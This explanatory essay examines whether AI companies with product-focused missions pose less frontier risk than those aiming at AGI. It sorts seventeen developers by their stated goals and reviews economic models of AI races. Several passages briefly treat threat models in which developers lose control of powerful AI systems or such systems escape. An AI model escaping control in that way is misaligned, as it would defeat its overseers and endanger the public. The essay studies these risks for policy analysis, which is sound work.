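# Does a Product-Focused Company Mission Predict Lower Frontier AI Risk than an AGI Mission?

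## What counts as an AGI mission or a product focus

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Companies define it differently, and some prefer another name for it. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability across most fields. Several developers of the most capable AI models name one or the other as their purpose. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, has AGI in its mission statement, and the founder of the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek calls it the company's destination. Other developers describe themselves as suppliers. Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada sell models to businesses and governments, and their public statements mostly concern customers and deployment.

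Product-focused companies may seem safer than companies that want to build AGI. If they are, a regulator or an investor could use a company's mission statement to help predict how much computing power it will buy, how it will release its models and how much it will invest in safety. Others, including some of the companies that want to build AGI, argue that the AGI companies are safer.

The argument for product focus is that customers' needs limit what a company builds. A bank that wants help with compliance paperwork needs a cheap, reliable model fitted to its records, and it gains little if the same model can also design proteins. A company that depends on such contracts would have no reason to fund ever more general systems, and it would avoid the capabilities that most worry safety researchers. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, made a point close to the commercial part of this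 argument in a January 2026 podcast interview, excerpted in Global Advisors' *Quote*. He described enterprises as complex systems that no "single abstraction like AGI" can fix.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, urges developers to build AI tools that people control and not to build AGI. In *Who's Involved?*, he lists nine companies that he says intend to build AGI or superintelligence. *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* (2023) raises a similar concern, that companies pursuing AGI may develop and deploy systems with particularly significant risks. It reports on a survey sent to 92 experts about 50 proposed safety practices. Of the 51 who replied, 98% agreed that AGI laboratories should assess risks and test for dangerous capabilities before deployment.

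Both arguments are about what companies build. They support the claim about missions only if a company's stated purpose is a good guide to what it builds, and that assumption is the weak point.

The case for an AGI mission is that a company that expects its models to match people at most work has to ask what happens if someone misuses them or if they stop doing what people want. A company that thinks AGI is a fantasy doesn't have this reason to ask. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, is the best-known holder of this position. It argues that powerful AI is probably coming anyway, and that it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier when it arrives.

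The Future of Life Institute's late-2025 comparison of company safety strategies gives this case some support. Anthropic had published an essay in 2023 that sets out three possible futures, from optimistic to pessimistic, depending on how hard it is to make AI systems behave as intended. Google DeepMind had published a long technical plan for preventing severe harm from AGI, which it defined as AI that performs at roughly the 99th percentile of skilled adults. A company is unlikely to write such a plan unless it expects AGI to exist.

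But the same comparison includes companies that believe in AGI and for which the institute found little or no strategy on existential risk. It found no public policy on the subject at DeepSeek or at Alibaba's cloud division. Z.ai, the Chinese company formerly called Zhipu, told the institute that it had no explicit strategy yet but was working on one. The institute also found no strategy at Elon Musk's xAI, an American company, only signs that it had begun to engage with the topic, so nationality cannot be the whole explanation. The comparison left out companies that sell tools and disclaim AGI, so it cannot show whether they do worse.

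The first case is mainly about how capable a company's models become, and the second about how carefully the company handles them. Both could be true of the same pair of companies, so any comparison has to consider capability and handling separately.

### Three parts of frontier risk

A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability available at the time. GPT-4, which led the field in 2023, would no longer qualify. Frontier AI risk is the chance of severe, large-scale harm from frontier models. The harm could come from misuse, such as an attacker getting help with a biological weapon, or from people losing control of a system.

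One company's contribution to that risk has three parts, and a rough expression shows how they combine:

*contribution ≈ capability added × share of dangerous uses that safeguards miss × spread*

**Capability added** is what the company makes possible that other developers' models could not already do. A laboratory adds a lot when it sets a new record and little directly when it matches last year's, although matching it may push the leading laboratories to move faster.

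**Safeguards** include training a model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring how customers use it, testing it before release, and protecting its parameters from theft.

**Spread** is how many copies of a model are running, who controls them, and whether the company can recall them. It is greatest with open weights, where the company publishes the model's parameters so anyone can download, run and modify the model.

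A company can score low on one part and high on another. As an invented example, suppose company A adds 10 units of capability, and its safeguards stop 95% of dangerous uses. Company B adds 2 units and publishes its weights, so its safeguards stop only 20%. With equal spread, A contributes 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 and B contributes 2 × 0.8 = 1.6, so the less capable model is about three times as dangerous. If A's safeguards stop only 80% of dangerous uses, A contributes 2.0 and becomes the more dangerous of the two. The ranking depends on how well the safeguards work, which is probably the hardest of the three parts to observe from outside.

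The expression simplifies in important ways. Some harms require a minimum level of skill, and a model below that level does not contribute to them, however widely it spreads. The parts also affect one another. A company that publishes a model's weights can no longer monitor how the model is used, and users can train away its refusals. Spread must also include copies that run inside the company, because a laboratory could lose control of a system it never released. A developer with no customers therefore does not automatically score zero. One example is Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024 to build only superintelligence. Until SSI releases a model, it has no spread outside the company, and its contribution to risk depends entirely on what it builds and how well it guards that system.

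Mistral shows the reverse pattern. It is known for releasing its models openly, so they spread widely and it has little control over them afterwards. How much this adds to frontier risk depends on how close the models are to the frontier. If they are far enough behind, others have already made the same capabilities available and Mistral adds little. If they catch up, the same release practices will matter much more, even if the company's mission stays the same.

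Frontier risk is also different from everyday product harm. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, runs a companion app, called Talkie abroad and Xingye in China, where users chat with virtual characters. ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO prospectus treasure-hunting!* puts the app's audience at about 20 million monthly users in the first nine months of 2025, and quotes the company's hope for a future in which "everyone has an AI companion that truly knows them". People can come to depend on such an app, and some may be badly harmed as a result. But this harm does not require a frontier model, and remedies such as age limits or content rules do nothing to stop someone from designing a pathogen. A product-first company with hundreds of millions of users could easily cause more everyday harm than an AGI laboratory and still contribute less to frontier risk. The two kinds of risk overlap when a product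 is itself a dangerous capability, as with a coding agent that finds software flaws, which is useful to customers and attackers for the same reason.

### Earlier attempts to sort AGI projects

For *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (2017), Seth Baum, who runs a small American think tank called the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, searched for every active AGI project and found 45. He classified them by their goals and other traits, based on what they had published. Corporate projects were more likely than academic ones to be active on safety.

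Three years later the institute repeated the exercise in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020), which coded seven attributes of each project, including its stated goals and its engagement with safety. According to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Artificial Intelligence* page, the survey found 72 projects in 37 countries, in three main clusters. The first was corporate projects that worked on safety and said they aimed to benefit humanity. The second was academic projects that did no safety work and wanted to advance knowledge. The third was small private companies that had various goals and did no safety work.

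The surveys cannot show that an AGI goal leads to safety work, because every project they covered was trying to build AGI, leaving no product-first companies for comparison. The companies in the first cluster, which named AGI and spoke of humanity, also did safety work. That fits the case for an AGI mission, but company size could explain it just as well, since a large company can afford a safety team and a university group or ten-person start-up usually cannot.

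Fitzgerald and colleagues also found that most corporate projects did not list profit among their goals, although many presumably sought it. Any study of mission statements has the same problem, because companies choose which goals to publish and tend to leave out the commercial ones. The surveys are also out of date, since Anthropic, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Mistral, Moonshot, SSI and xAI were all founded after the 2020 survey.

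### A rule for sorting companies

Three classes cover the companies at or near the frontier. The rule for assigning them has four steps:

1. Start from the company's most formal statement of purpose, such as a charter, a mission statement or a filing to investors. Turn to interviews with founders where nothing more formal is at hand.
2. If the company names AGI or superintelligence as its goal, or describes AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work without using either name, class it as **AGI-mission**.
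3. If that goal belongs to a laboratory or division inside a company with a large business in other products, class the whole company as **mixed**. This step overrides the second.
4. If the company names products, customers or deployment and leaves AGI out, class it as **product-first**.

Conduct plays no part. A rule that looked at data centres or safety staff would build the answer into the question.

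The statements vary in quality. Those for most American AGI developers come from Aguirre's list, which quotes founders and chief executives second-hand. Those for several Chinese companies come from *Does China care about AGI?* (Chan, 2026), an issue of Kyle Chan's newsletter High Capacity that collects Chinese technology leaders' comments on AGI. Z.ai trades in Hong Kong as Knowledge Atlas Technology, and its entry comes from that company's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*. MiniMax's entry comes from its draft prospectus, and Mistral's comes from the company's page about itself, *Putting frontier AI in everyone's hands*.

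The remaining five companies use more ordinary corporate language. Microsoft's entry is the mission statement it adopted in 2015, and Amazon's is its long-standing description of its aim. IBM's is a slogan for watsonx, the platform it uses to sell AI models. Cohere's comes from its job advertisements, and the entry for Naver, the South Korean search company, comes from its AI principles.

| Country | Company | Class | Stated goal | Source and date |
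|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | OpenAI | AGI-mission | "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" | Mission statement, 2018, in Aguirre |
| United States | Anthropic | AGI-mission (by description) | "powerful AI" | Dario Amodei, chief executive, in Aguirre, about early 2025 |
| United States | xAI | AGI-mission | "to build a good AGI" | Elon Musk, 2023, in Aguirre |
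| United States | SSI | AGI-mission | "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence" | Founding statement, 2024, in Aguirre |
| United States and United Kingdom | Google (Google DeepMind) | Mixed | "pushing forward research into general AI" | Demis Hassabis, head of the laboratory, on its 2014 sale to Google, in Aguirre |
| United States | Meta | Mixed | "Our long term vision is to build general intelligence" | Mark Zuckerberg, 2024, in Aguirre |
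| United States | Microsoft | Mixed | "to empower every person and every organization on the planet to achieve more" | Mission statement, 2015 |
| United States | Amazon | Mixed | "Earth's most customer-centric company" | Company aim, long-standing |
| United States | IBM | Product-first | "AI for business" | watsonx slogan, from 2023 |
| China | DeepSeek | AGI-mission | "Our destination is AGI" | Liang Wenfeng, founder, 2024, in Chan |
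| China | Z.ai (Zhipu) | AGI-mission | "driven by the faith in AGI" | Knowledge Atlas Technology, March 2026 |
| China | Moonshot | AGI-mission | a "moonshot" to reach AGI | Yang Zhilin, founder, on the company's name, in Chan, February 2026 |
| China | MiniMax | AGI-mission (by description) | "the full range of human intellectual tasks" | Draft prospectus of MiniMax, late 2025 |
| China | Alibaba | Mixed | "AGI is not the endpoint of development but a completely new starting point" | Eddie Wu, chief executive, autumn 2025, in Chan |
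| France | Mistral | Product-first | "make frontier AI open to all" | Company page of Mistral, 2026 |
| Canada | Cohere | Product-first | "training and deploying frontier models for developers and enterprises" | Job advertisements, about 2024 |
| South Korea | Naver | Product-first | "human-centered AI" | AI principles, 2021 |

Eight of the 17 companies are AGI-mission, five are mixed and four are product-first. No Chinese company in the table is product-first, and three of the four product-first companies come from outside both the United States and China. Those three also have far less money than Google or OpenAI. A simple comparison of the classes would therefore partly be a comparison of countries and budgets, so a difference in conduct between classes could have nothing to do with mission.

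### Where the sorting is hard

Z.ai and MiniMax best illustrate how much the meaning of AGI can vary between companies. They listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange within days of each other in January 2026, and each had to explain its purpose to investors. According to ChinaTalk, each envisioned AGI in a way that suited the products it already sold.

Z.ai, then called Zhipu, told investors that large language models are the main route to higher machine intelligence. It laid out five stages: pretraining, alignment and reasoning, self-learning, self-perception, and consciousness. It warned that it could not guarantee reaching the last two. The company sells access to language models through the cloud or on customers' own machines. By its account, a customer who buys the current model is paying for a step towards AGI.

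MiniMax described its aim as AI that can perform the full range of human intellectual tasks. It argued that because human interaction involves sound and images as well as text, developers should train models on all three together. That conclusion fits its main products, a companion app and the video generator Hailuo AI, which brought in 35% and 33% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2025, according to its draft prospectus.

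Z.ai has since put the link between AGI and sales into a formula. Knowledge Atlas Technology told shareholders in March 2026:

*AGI commercial value = upper bound of intelligence × token consumption scale*

Tokens are the chunks of text that a model reads and writes, and customers pay by the token. The formula makes the two missions hard to separate, since the company earns more when its model is smarter and when it is more heavily used. It also counts against the idea that a company selling tools doesn't need more general systems. As evidence, Z.ai reported that demand still exceeded supply after it raised the price of access to its models by 83% in a few months. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the company also described a shortage of computing power since February 2026, and a shortage raises prices whether or not customers are paying for extra intelligence.

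Even within Z.ai, the definition of AGI varies by speaker. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* quotes the company's chief executive, Zhang Peng, describing a different path, in which developers first build a brain, then give it hands and feet and let it learn from what happens when it acts on the world. In a podcast that Chan cites, Zhang said Zhipu's original aim was to explore what AGI is, not simply to make money.

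MiniMax's classification depends on which document is used. A company profile reproduced by Caproasia describes it as an AGI technology company, and its founder, Yan Junjie, has explained his route to AGI in an interview. The overview in the draft prospectus describes the goal without using the term. By August 2026, the description was gone too. In the business review of MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026*, the mission is "Intelligence with Everyone", and the company promises frontier performance at an affordable price. On that document alone, MiniMax would be product-first. Sales to developers and enterprises also rose from 30% to 63% of revenue in a year. The table lists MiniMax as AGI-mission because the prospectus was the fuller statement of purpose, but coding it as product-first would not be a mistake.

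Chinese companies' missions are also harder to classify because the Chinese term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can mean general-purpose AI, as opposed to AI for a single task. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* examines this ambiguity, which affects official documents most. Company leaders have often been clearer. Liang used the English abbreviation when he stated DeepSeek's goal, and Wu defined AGI as a system with human-level general cognitive abilities before saying that AI would move on to superintelligence. If a Chinese company uses the Chinese term without clarifying it, its statement is weaker evidence of an AGI mission.

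The Anthropic entry probably matters more than any other in the table. Aguirre lists Anthropic among companies that have "explicitly stated" an intention to build AGI or superintelligence, yet he writes in its entry that Amodei dislikes the term AGI and has not explicitly said that he wants to build powerful AI. Aguirre also notes that many people would use "AGI" for what Amodei calls powerful AI. A rule based only on the word would drop Anthropic from the AGI-mission class, and might move it to product-first because it sells to businesses. Anthropic has published more on safety than most of its rivals, so moving it could reverse a comparison between two such small groups. The second step of the rule therefore counts descriptions as well as names, so that a company's choice of vocabulary doesn't decide the result.

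Companies are also hard to classify when a parent and its laboratory have different missions. Hassabis has said that the agreement under which Google bought DeepMind committed the laboratory to pursue general AI, and DeepMind has an AGI mission by any reading. But Google sells advertising, cloud computing and phones, and it pays for DeepMind's chips and puts the resulting models into its products. Meta and Alibaba are in a similar position. Microsoft and Amazon have company missions about customers, but Amazon has had a division with AGI in its name since 2023, and Microsoft set up a superintelligence team in November 2025. A two-way classification would have to put each of these five companies in a single category. Aguirre's list groups Meta and Alibaba with OpenAI and omits Microsoft and Amazon, which makes those two look more like IBM than they are.

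OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta and Alibaba have all changed how they describe their goals, so a class assigned in one year may not fit the next.

Mistral is in some ways the clearest product-first case. In April 2024 Mensch told the New York Times that "The whole AGI rhetoric is about creating God" and that, as an atheist, he did not believe in AGI. Hogg (2024) noted in *Millennial boss of French OpenAI challenger says tech CEOs' obsession with AI* that Mensch was also calling for light regulation in Europe, which gave him a reason to play down the more alarming possibilities. By January 2026 his tone had softened, and he said in the podcast interview that AGI is to a large extent a "north star" for making a system better over time.

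A company that pursues that goal keeps improving its models, whatever its chief executive believes about where the process ends. Mistral seems to want to build more than narrow tools. On its own page, it promises frontier AI to everyone, talks about solving the world's hardest problems, and lists defence and energy among the industries it serves.

Mensch is also sceptical about extreme risks. Around the AI summit in India in February 2026, he dismissed many of the warnings as "distraction tactics", according to *CEO of Mistral AI says warnings about extreme risks of artificial intelligence*. Someone who thinks that has little reason to spend money guarding against such risks. Mistral's disbelief in AGI may limit both the capability it adds and the safeguards it applies, so the two opening arguments point to opposite conclusions about its risk.

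## What economic theory and studies of other industries predict

Economists call a statement cheap talk when it costs nothing to make and nobody can hold the speaker to it. Most company missions are close to cheap talk. An AI company can announce an AGI mission to impress investors, or a mission of only making useful tools to reassure regulators, and it can buy the same chips either way.

Outsiders can learn more about a company from its mission if the mission changes who joins the company, who funds it or what it may legally do. But even a sincere mission may have little effect if competition pushes every company towards the same conduct. Economic theory covers both points, and there is some evidence on missions from other industries.

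### When a stated mission carries information

The standard theory of mission-driven organisations is from Besley and Ghatak's *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (2005), which defines a mission as the features of a project that make some employers and workers value its success beyond the money they earn from it. A charity can have a mission in this sense, and so can a for-profit company whose staff care about what it makes.

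In their model, an employer hires a worker for a project that either succeeds or fails. More effort makes success more likely, but the employer can't observe effort, so it pays a bonus for success. If success is worth *P* to the employer and a smaller amount *M* to the worker personally, and the worker has no good offer elsewhere, the employer's best bonus is (*P* − *M*)/2 and the probability of success is (*P* + *M*)/2. If *P* is 0.6, a worker who is indifferent to the mission (*M* = 0) gets a bonus of 0.3 and succeeds 30% of the time. A worker who values success at 0.3 gets a bonus of 0.15 and succeeds 45% of the time. Because the employer gets more effort for half the bonus, workers tend to end up at employers who share their mission.

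An AGI mission could therefore have effects even if executives adopted it for publicity. People who want to build AGI would apply to companies that promise to build it, and would work harder once hired. Because that extra effort goes toward the mission's goal, an AGI mission should produce more capability for the same money, but more safety work only if safety is part of why staff joined. The theory gives no general reason to expect AGI companies to be more careful.

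Besley and Ghatak assume that everyone can see what everyone else cares about, so a company that only pretends to have a mission would not fool anyone in their model, though it might in practice. High pay elsewhere also weakens the sorting. When profit-seeking employers are productive enough, a mission-driven employer has to raise its own bonuses to keep its staff. AI companies of every kind compete for many of the same researchers, and a very well-paid job attracts people who care only about the pay.

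Henderson and Van den Steen (2015), in *Why Do Firms Have "Purpose"?*, offer a theory in which a real mission differs from a slogan because carrying it out costs the company money. They argue that a socially minded purpose can raise profits because workers accept lower wages and work harder when their job shows others, and themselves, what kind of people they are. A purpose that cost the company nothing would not have this effect, because any company could adopt it and working there would show nothing about a person.

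Naming AGI as a goal may be weak evidence of what a company cares about, because the statement can attract money from investors who expect AGI to be very profitable. A product focus is just as easy to claim when customers and regulators like to hear it. Holding back a finished model, or reserving a fixed share of compute for safety research, is better evidence because it costs the company money.

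Investors can sort themselves by mission too. Besley and Ghatak expect donors to choose non-profits whose missions they share, but also note that a donor with other aims can make a gift conditional on changing the mission. An AI company is in a similar position if it needs more money than believers in its mission can supply. Who invests early may be evidence of the company's purpose, but later investors may care mainly about the return.

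Legal commitments are stronger because they still bind a company after its leaders leave or change their minds. Besley and Ghatak suggest a board of trustees as one protection against "mission drift." But the content of the commitment matters. A binding promise to build something, like the one Hassabis described in Google's purchase of DeepMind, is evidence about capability, but it does not oblige anyone to build it carefully.

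### The original race model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled what happens when several teams want to build the first powerful AI and can go faster by taking fewer precautions. The model has five steps:

1. Each team has a level of skill at building AI, *c*, which falls at random between 0 and a maximum, *µ*.
2. Each team chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
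3. A team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first.
4. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
5. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds.

The letter *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who succeeds, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum skill, *µ*, determines how much a team gains by cutting precautions. When *µ* is large, teams differ a lot in skill, so cutting precautions rarely changes who wins.

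The simplest case is the one in which no team knows how skilled anyone is, including itself. Suppose there are *n* teams and one of them lowers its safety by a tiny amount, *ε*. Its chance of winning goes up by *ε*/*µ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*, so it expects to gain *εse*/*µ*. But it had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that event its AI is now more likely to fail, which costs it *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

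*s = µ / (e × n)*

Safety cannot exceed 1, so there is no risk when *µ* is at least *en*. Otherwise, the chance of disaster is 1 − *µ*/(*en*), which rises with enmity (*e*) and the number of teams (*n*).

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own skill and for teams that know everyone's. Setting *µ* to 1 in their formulas gives these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows every team's |
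|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

The race is more dangerous when teams know how strong they or their rivals are, because they can judge when a risk is worth taking. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to gamble, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has more reason to cut precautions. Adding teams usually raises the risk too, except when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own. In that case, more teams make it more likely that the winner is a skilled one that didn't need to gamble.

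In this model, a mission would affect risk mainly through enmity, which it could raise or lower. A company that wants AGI to benefit everyone, and trusts its rivals to see to that, has low enmity and can accept someone else winning, while a company that thinks only it can be trusted with AGI has high enmity and would accept more risk to get there first. "Ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity" is compatible with both views, so predicting risk from a mission would also require knowing what the company thinks of its competitors.

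The model also has only one prize, and only the winner's precautions count. It therefore fits a race to a single decisive invention better than a market in which several companies release AI models every few months.

### Newer models of the race

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while spending on safety lowers the chance of doom but slows the firm down. Its main result is that splitting an industry among more firms makes it more dangerous even if total resources stay the same, because each firm shifts a larger share of its resources to speed.

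There is also a critical number of firms above which the expected value of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative for each firm, yet firms keep racing. Dziuda said in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the economists work, that they do so "[b]ecause other firms are racing." A firm that drops out would still suffer from a disaster caused by a rival, so it may as well stay in and hope to win. This fits the behaviour of AI executives who warn about the technology while spending heavily on it.

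In this model, extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but they reduce the risk of doom when there are few firms and increase it when there are many. So a rich AGI company is not necessarily more dangerous than a poor one.

A mission could change how much a firm values being first or how much it wants to avoid a disaster. It could also act as a commitment to caution. According to UChicago Harris, if one company convincingly commits to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. But a mission may not convince competitors, because it may be cheap talk.

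In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change their development speed at any time, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances at a steady rate, slower than a firm developing at full speed. A disaster can happen only while the leading firm's capability exceeds the level that safety research can handle, and it would permanently end both firms' profits. Each firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's.

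The outcome depends on how dangerous it is to get ahead of safety research. If the danger is low, the firms race, because either one could profit by speeding up if both were going slower. If the danger is high, racing forever is not an equilibrium, and the firms can hold themselves to the pace of safety research. In between, both outcomes are possible, because each firm will race if its rival always races and hold back if it expects its rival to hold back.

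When the danger is constant above the safe level, the boundaries between these regions are simple:

*lower boundary = (1 − g) × (α − β)*

*upper boundary = (1 − g) × α*

Here *g* is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of top development speed, *α* is how strongly a firm's own capability raises its profit, and *β* is how strongly its rival's capability lowers it. With *g* at 0.5, *α* at 2 and *β* at 1, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1, so a danger of 0.9 allows either outcome. If both firms have a mission that makes capability valuable for its own sake, and this raises *α* to 3, the boundaries move to 1 and 1.5 and the same danger leads only to racing.

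A mission about avoiding harm encourages restraint. Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms care about a disaster only because it would end their profits, and they note that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about the losses to society. A mission that aims both to build AGI and to avoid harm could therefore make a company more or less cautious.

In the middle region, a company's public statements could matter even if they are not binding, because what each firm does depends on what it expects from the other. Both would usually prefer the slower outcome, so neither has much reason to lie about wanting it. But each also has to notice if the other speeds up. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when a firm can hide a new model for a long time before deploying it, since it can build a larger lead before its rival responds. This favours companies that release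 products often. A laboratory like SSI, which planned to sell nothing before superintelligence, gives its rivals much less to observe.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, puts numbers on the cost of racing. Each laboratory chooses how much of its compute to spend on making models more capable. In words, its payoff is:

*chance that everyone survives × discount for arriving late × (prize × chance of winning it + own stake)*

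Only one laboratory can win the prize, which is commercial leadership, but each has a stake, which is what it is worth if there is no catastrophe, regardless of who wins. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the value of all of them. A laboratory that speeds up therefore gets the full benefit of its better odds of winning but bears only part of the added danger.

Gan asks how much one more month of delay would have to reduce the total hazard for a laboratory to accept it. If all the laboratories followed a common rule, they would accept the delay for a reduction of 0.25 percentage points, just enough to offset the loss from waiting. Three competing laboratories would require 8.3 points, 33 times as much. Competition for the prize accounts for 7.5 of those points.

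In the main scenario, three racing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they follow a common rule, the same progress takes 69 months and the chance of catastrophe falls to 6%. If they still decide separately but speed no longer affects who wins the prize, it takes 55 months and the chance is 12%.

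These figures illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also set the strength of the contest so that racing laboratories would put half their compute into capability research, and this assumption largely makes the prize the main cause. The contest's share of the risk also depends on the order of the calculation. Removing the contest first closes about 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. If each laboratory first has to count all the danger it creates, the contest accounts for only 39% of the gap.

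A mission could increase either the prize, which is how much a laboratory values winning, or the stake, which is how much it values survival, whoever wins. In Gan's main case, the prize is three times the stake. If all three laboratories valued survival twice as much, the 8.3 points would fall to about 5.8. If they instead valued winning twice as much, that figure would rise to about 10.8. Wanting a good outcome from AGI and wanting to be the company that builds it therefore have opposite effects.

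This model has no natural place for a product-first company. Gan leaves revenue from current customers out of the payoff, so the laboratories care only about where they stand at the end. The model would therefore be a poor description of a company that depends on this year's contracts. The omission may not distort much for a laboratory like the one described in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), whose 2026 accounts show at least 73% of compute spending going to uses other than serving paying customers.

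Gan also finds that openness could remove the race. If every laboratory immediately published all its capability research, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. Mistral's promise of open frontier AI would not achieve this alone, because a single open company among closed ones leaves most of the race in place. The danger in Gan's model is loss of control, so the result does not apply to people who download an open AI model to misuse it.

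The models disagree about whether one careful company would make the others more careful. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect rivals to slow down in response to a credible commitment. In Gan's model, rivals slow down if the prize is large enough compared with the stake and speed up otherwise, and the main case is exactly at the threshold. In that case, a large act of restraint by one company slows its rivals only partially and reduces risk much less than a rule that binds everyone. If Gan is right, a sincere safety mission at one company would show in that company's conduct but do little to reduce the total risk.

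### How much a mission adds to spending

A simpler contest shows how much a mission might matter for spending on compute. The numbers below are an invented illustration.

Two firms compete for a prize, which is worth *V₁* to firm 1 and *V₂* to firm 2. Each firm's chance of winning equals its share of their total spending, and neither gets its money back if it loses. If they spend *x₁* and *x₂*, firm 1 expects to gain:

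*V₁ × x₁ / (x₁ + x₂) − x₁*

It keeps spending until another dollar adds exactly a dollar to its expected winnings, which happens when *V₁x₂* = (*x₁* + *x₂*)². For firm 2, the condition is *V₂x₁* = (*x₁* + *x₂*)². Putting the two together gives *x₁*/*x₂* = *V₁*/*V₂*, so the firms spend in proportion to how much they value winning. The amounts are:

*x₁ = V₁²V₂ / (V₁ + V₂)²*

*x₂ = V₁V₂² / (V₁ + V₂)²*

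Suppose both firms expect the same commercial prize, but firm 1 also has a mission that makes winning worth more to it.

| Commercial prize | Extra value of the mission to firm 1 | Firm 1 spends | Firm 2 spends | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 60 | 37.9 | 23.7 | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 60 | 264.8 | 249.8 | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | 600 | 378.7 | 236.7 | 1.60 |

The mission leads firm 1 to spend 60% more than firm 2 when the prize is 100, but only 6% more when the prize is 1,000. It adds a similar amount to firm 1's spending in both cases, about 13 in the small market and 15 in the large one, but 15 is hard to notice when both firms would spend about 250 anyway. If AI companies behave roughly this way, missions should have predicted spending better when the market was small.

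The exception is the last row, where the mission's value grows along with the market and the gap stays at 60%. This could happen if a company cares more about AGI as AGI gets closer, or if it sees AGI and commercial success as the same thing. Z.ai's formula for the commercial value of AGI comes close to the second view.

The example also assumes that both firms expect the same commercial prize, but the size of the prize each expects may matter more than its mission. Suppose firm 1 expects AGI to be worth 1,000, while firm 2 doesn't believe in AGI and expects only 100 from selling tools. Firm 1 then spends 82.6 and firm 2 spends 8.3, a ratio of ten to one that doesn't depend on their missions. Both spend far less than the 250 each would spend if they both expected 1,000, because firm 1 has little competition. Mensch's statement that he doesn't believe in AGI may be informative mainly because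 it reveals how large a prize he expects. If he came to expect a larger one, Mistral could want to spend much more without changing its mission.

The example lets each firm spend whatever it likes, but real companies have budgets, and Google can spend more freely than Cohere. The example also has a single winner, although several AI companies can make money at once. Most importantly, it leaves out safety, because its firms cannot cause a disaster or spend anything on preventing one. Two real companies could spend the same amount and still pose very different risks.

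### Why caution may converge

The answer changes when a similar contest includes safety. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), each player chooses how tightly to restrict a risky technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful, and each player's chance of winning depends on how powerful their technology is relative to the others'. The rule that sets these chances generalizes the one in the spending example. But if any player's technology passes an unknown danger point, everyone suffers a catastrophe.

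A player that is more careful than its rivals lowers its own chance of winning without reducing the danger, which the loosest player sets. It therefore loosens its restrictions until they match the others'. Polborn shows that in any stable outcome where players don't randomise, they all choose the same restrictions, even if they value winning very differently. How loose those restrictions can get depends only on the player that most wants to win. If a small advantage in power nearly decides the contest, all players drop their restrictions completely, even when each values the prize far less than it fears the catastrophe.

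Companies with different missions could therefore differ in spending but not in safety. In the spending contest, the firm more eager to win outspends its rival. In Polborn's model, that firm's rival becomes as incautious as it is, so a company whose mission makes it unusually afraid of catastrophe ends up no safer than the others.

This assumes that only the least strict company's restrictions matter, which is plausible for some dangers. If one company publishes a model that gives useful help with a biological weapon, another company's refusal to give the same help achieves little. The assumption is less convincing for loss of control, because each powerful system could escape separately, so a careful company would remove one source of danger. Gan's model adds up the hazard from each laboratory in this way.

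Polborn also finds that two competitors are usually more dangerous than many, because a small increase in power is less likely to decide the winner when there are many competitors. Armstrong and colleagues, Gan, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues mostly find the opposite. Theory therefore does not settle whether another product-first company at the frontier would make the race safer, even if that company were careful.

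*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some evidence that competitors copy each other's risks. Participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development in a simplified race. A rival's unsafe choice in the previous round strongly predicted a player's own unsafe choice, with a coefficient of 0.83. In the same model, the player's first choice, perhaps the closest thing in the experiment to a disposition, had a coefficient of 0.21. People in a short game have no staff, investors or charter to hold them to their original intentions, so the experiment probably understates how much a well-protected mission could influence a company's choices.

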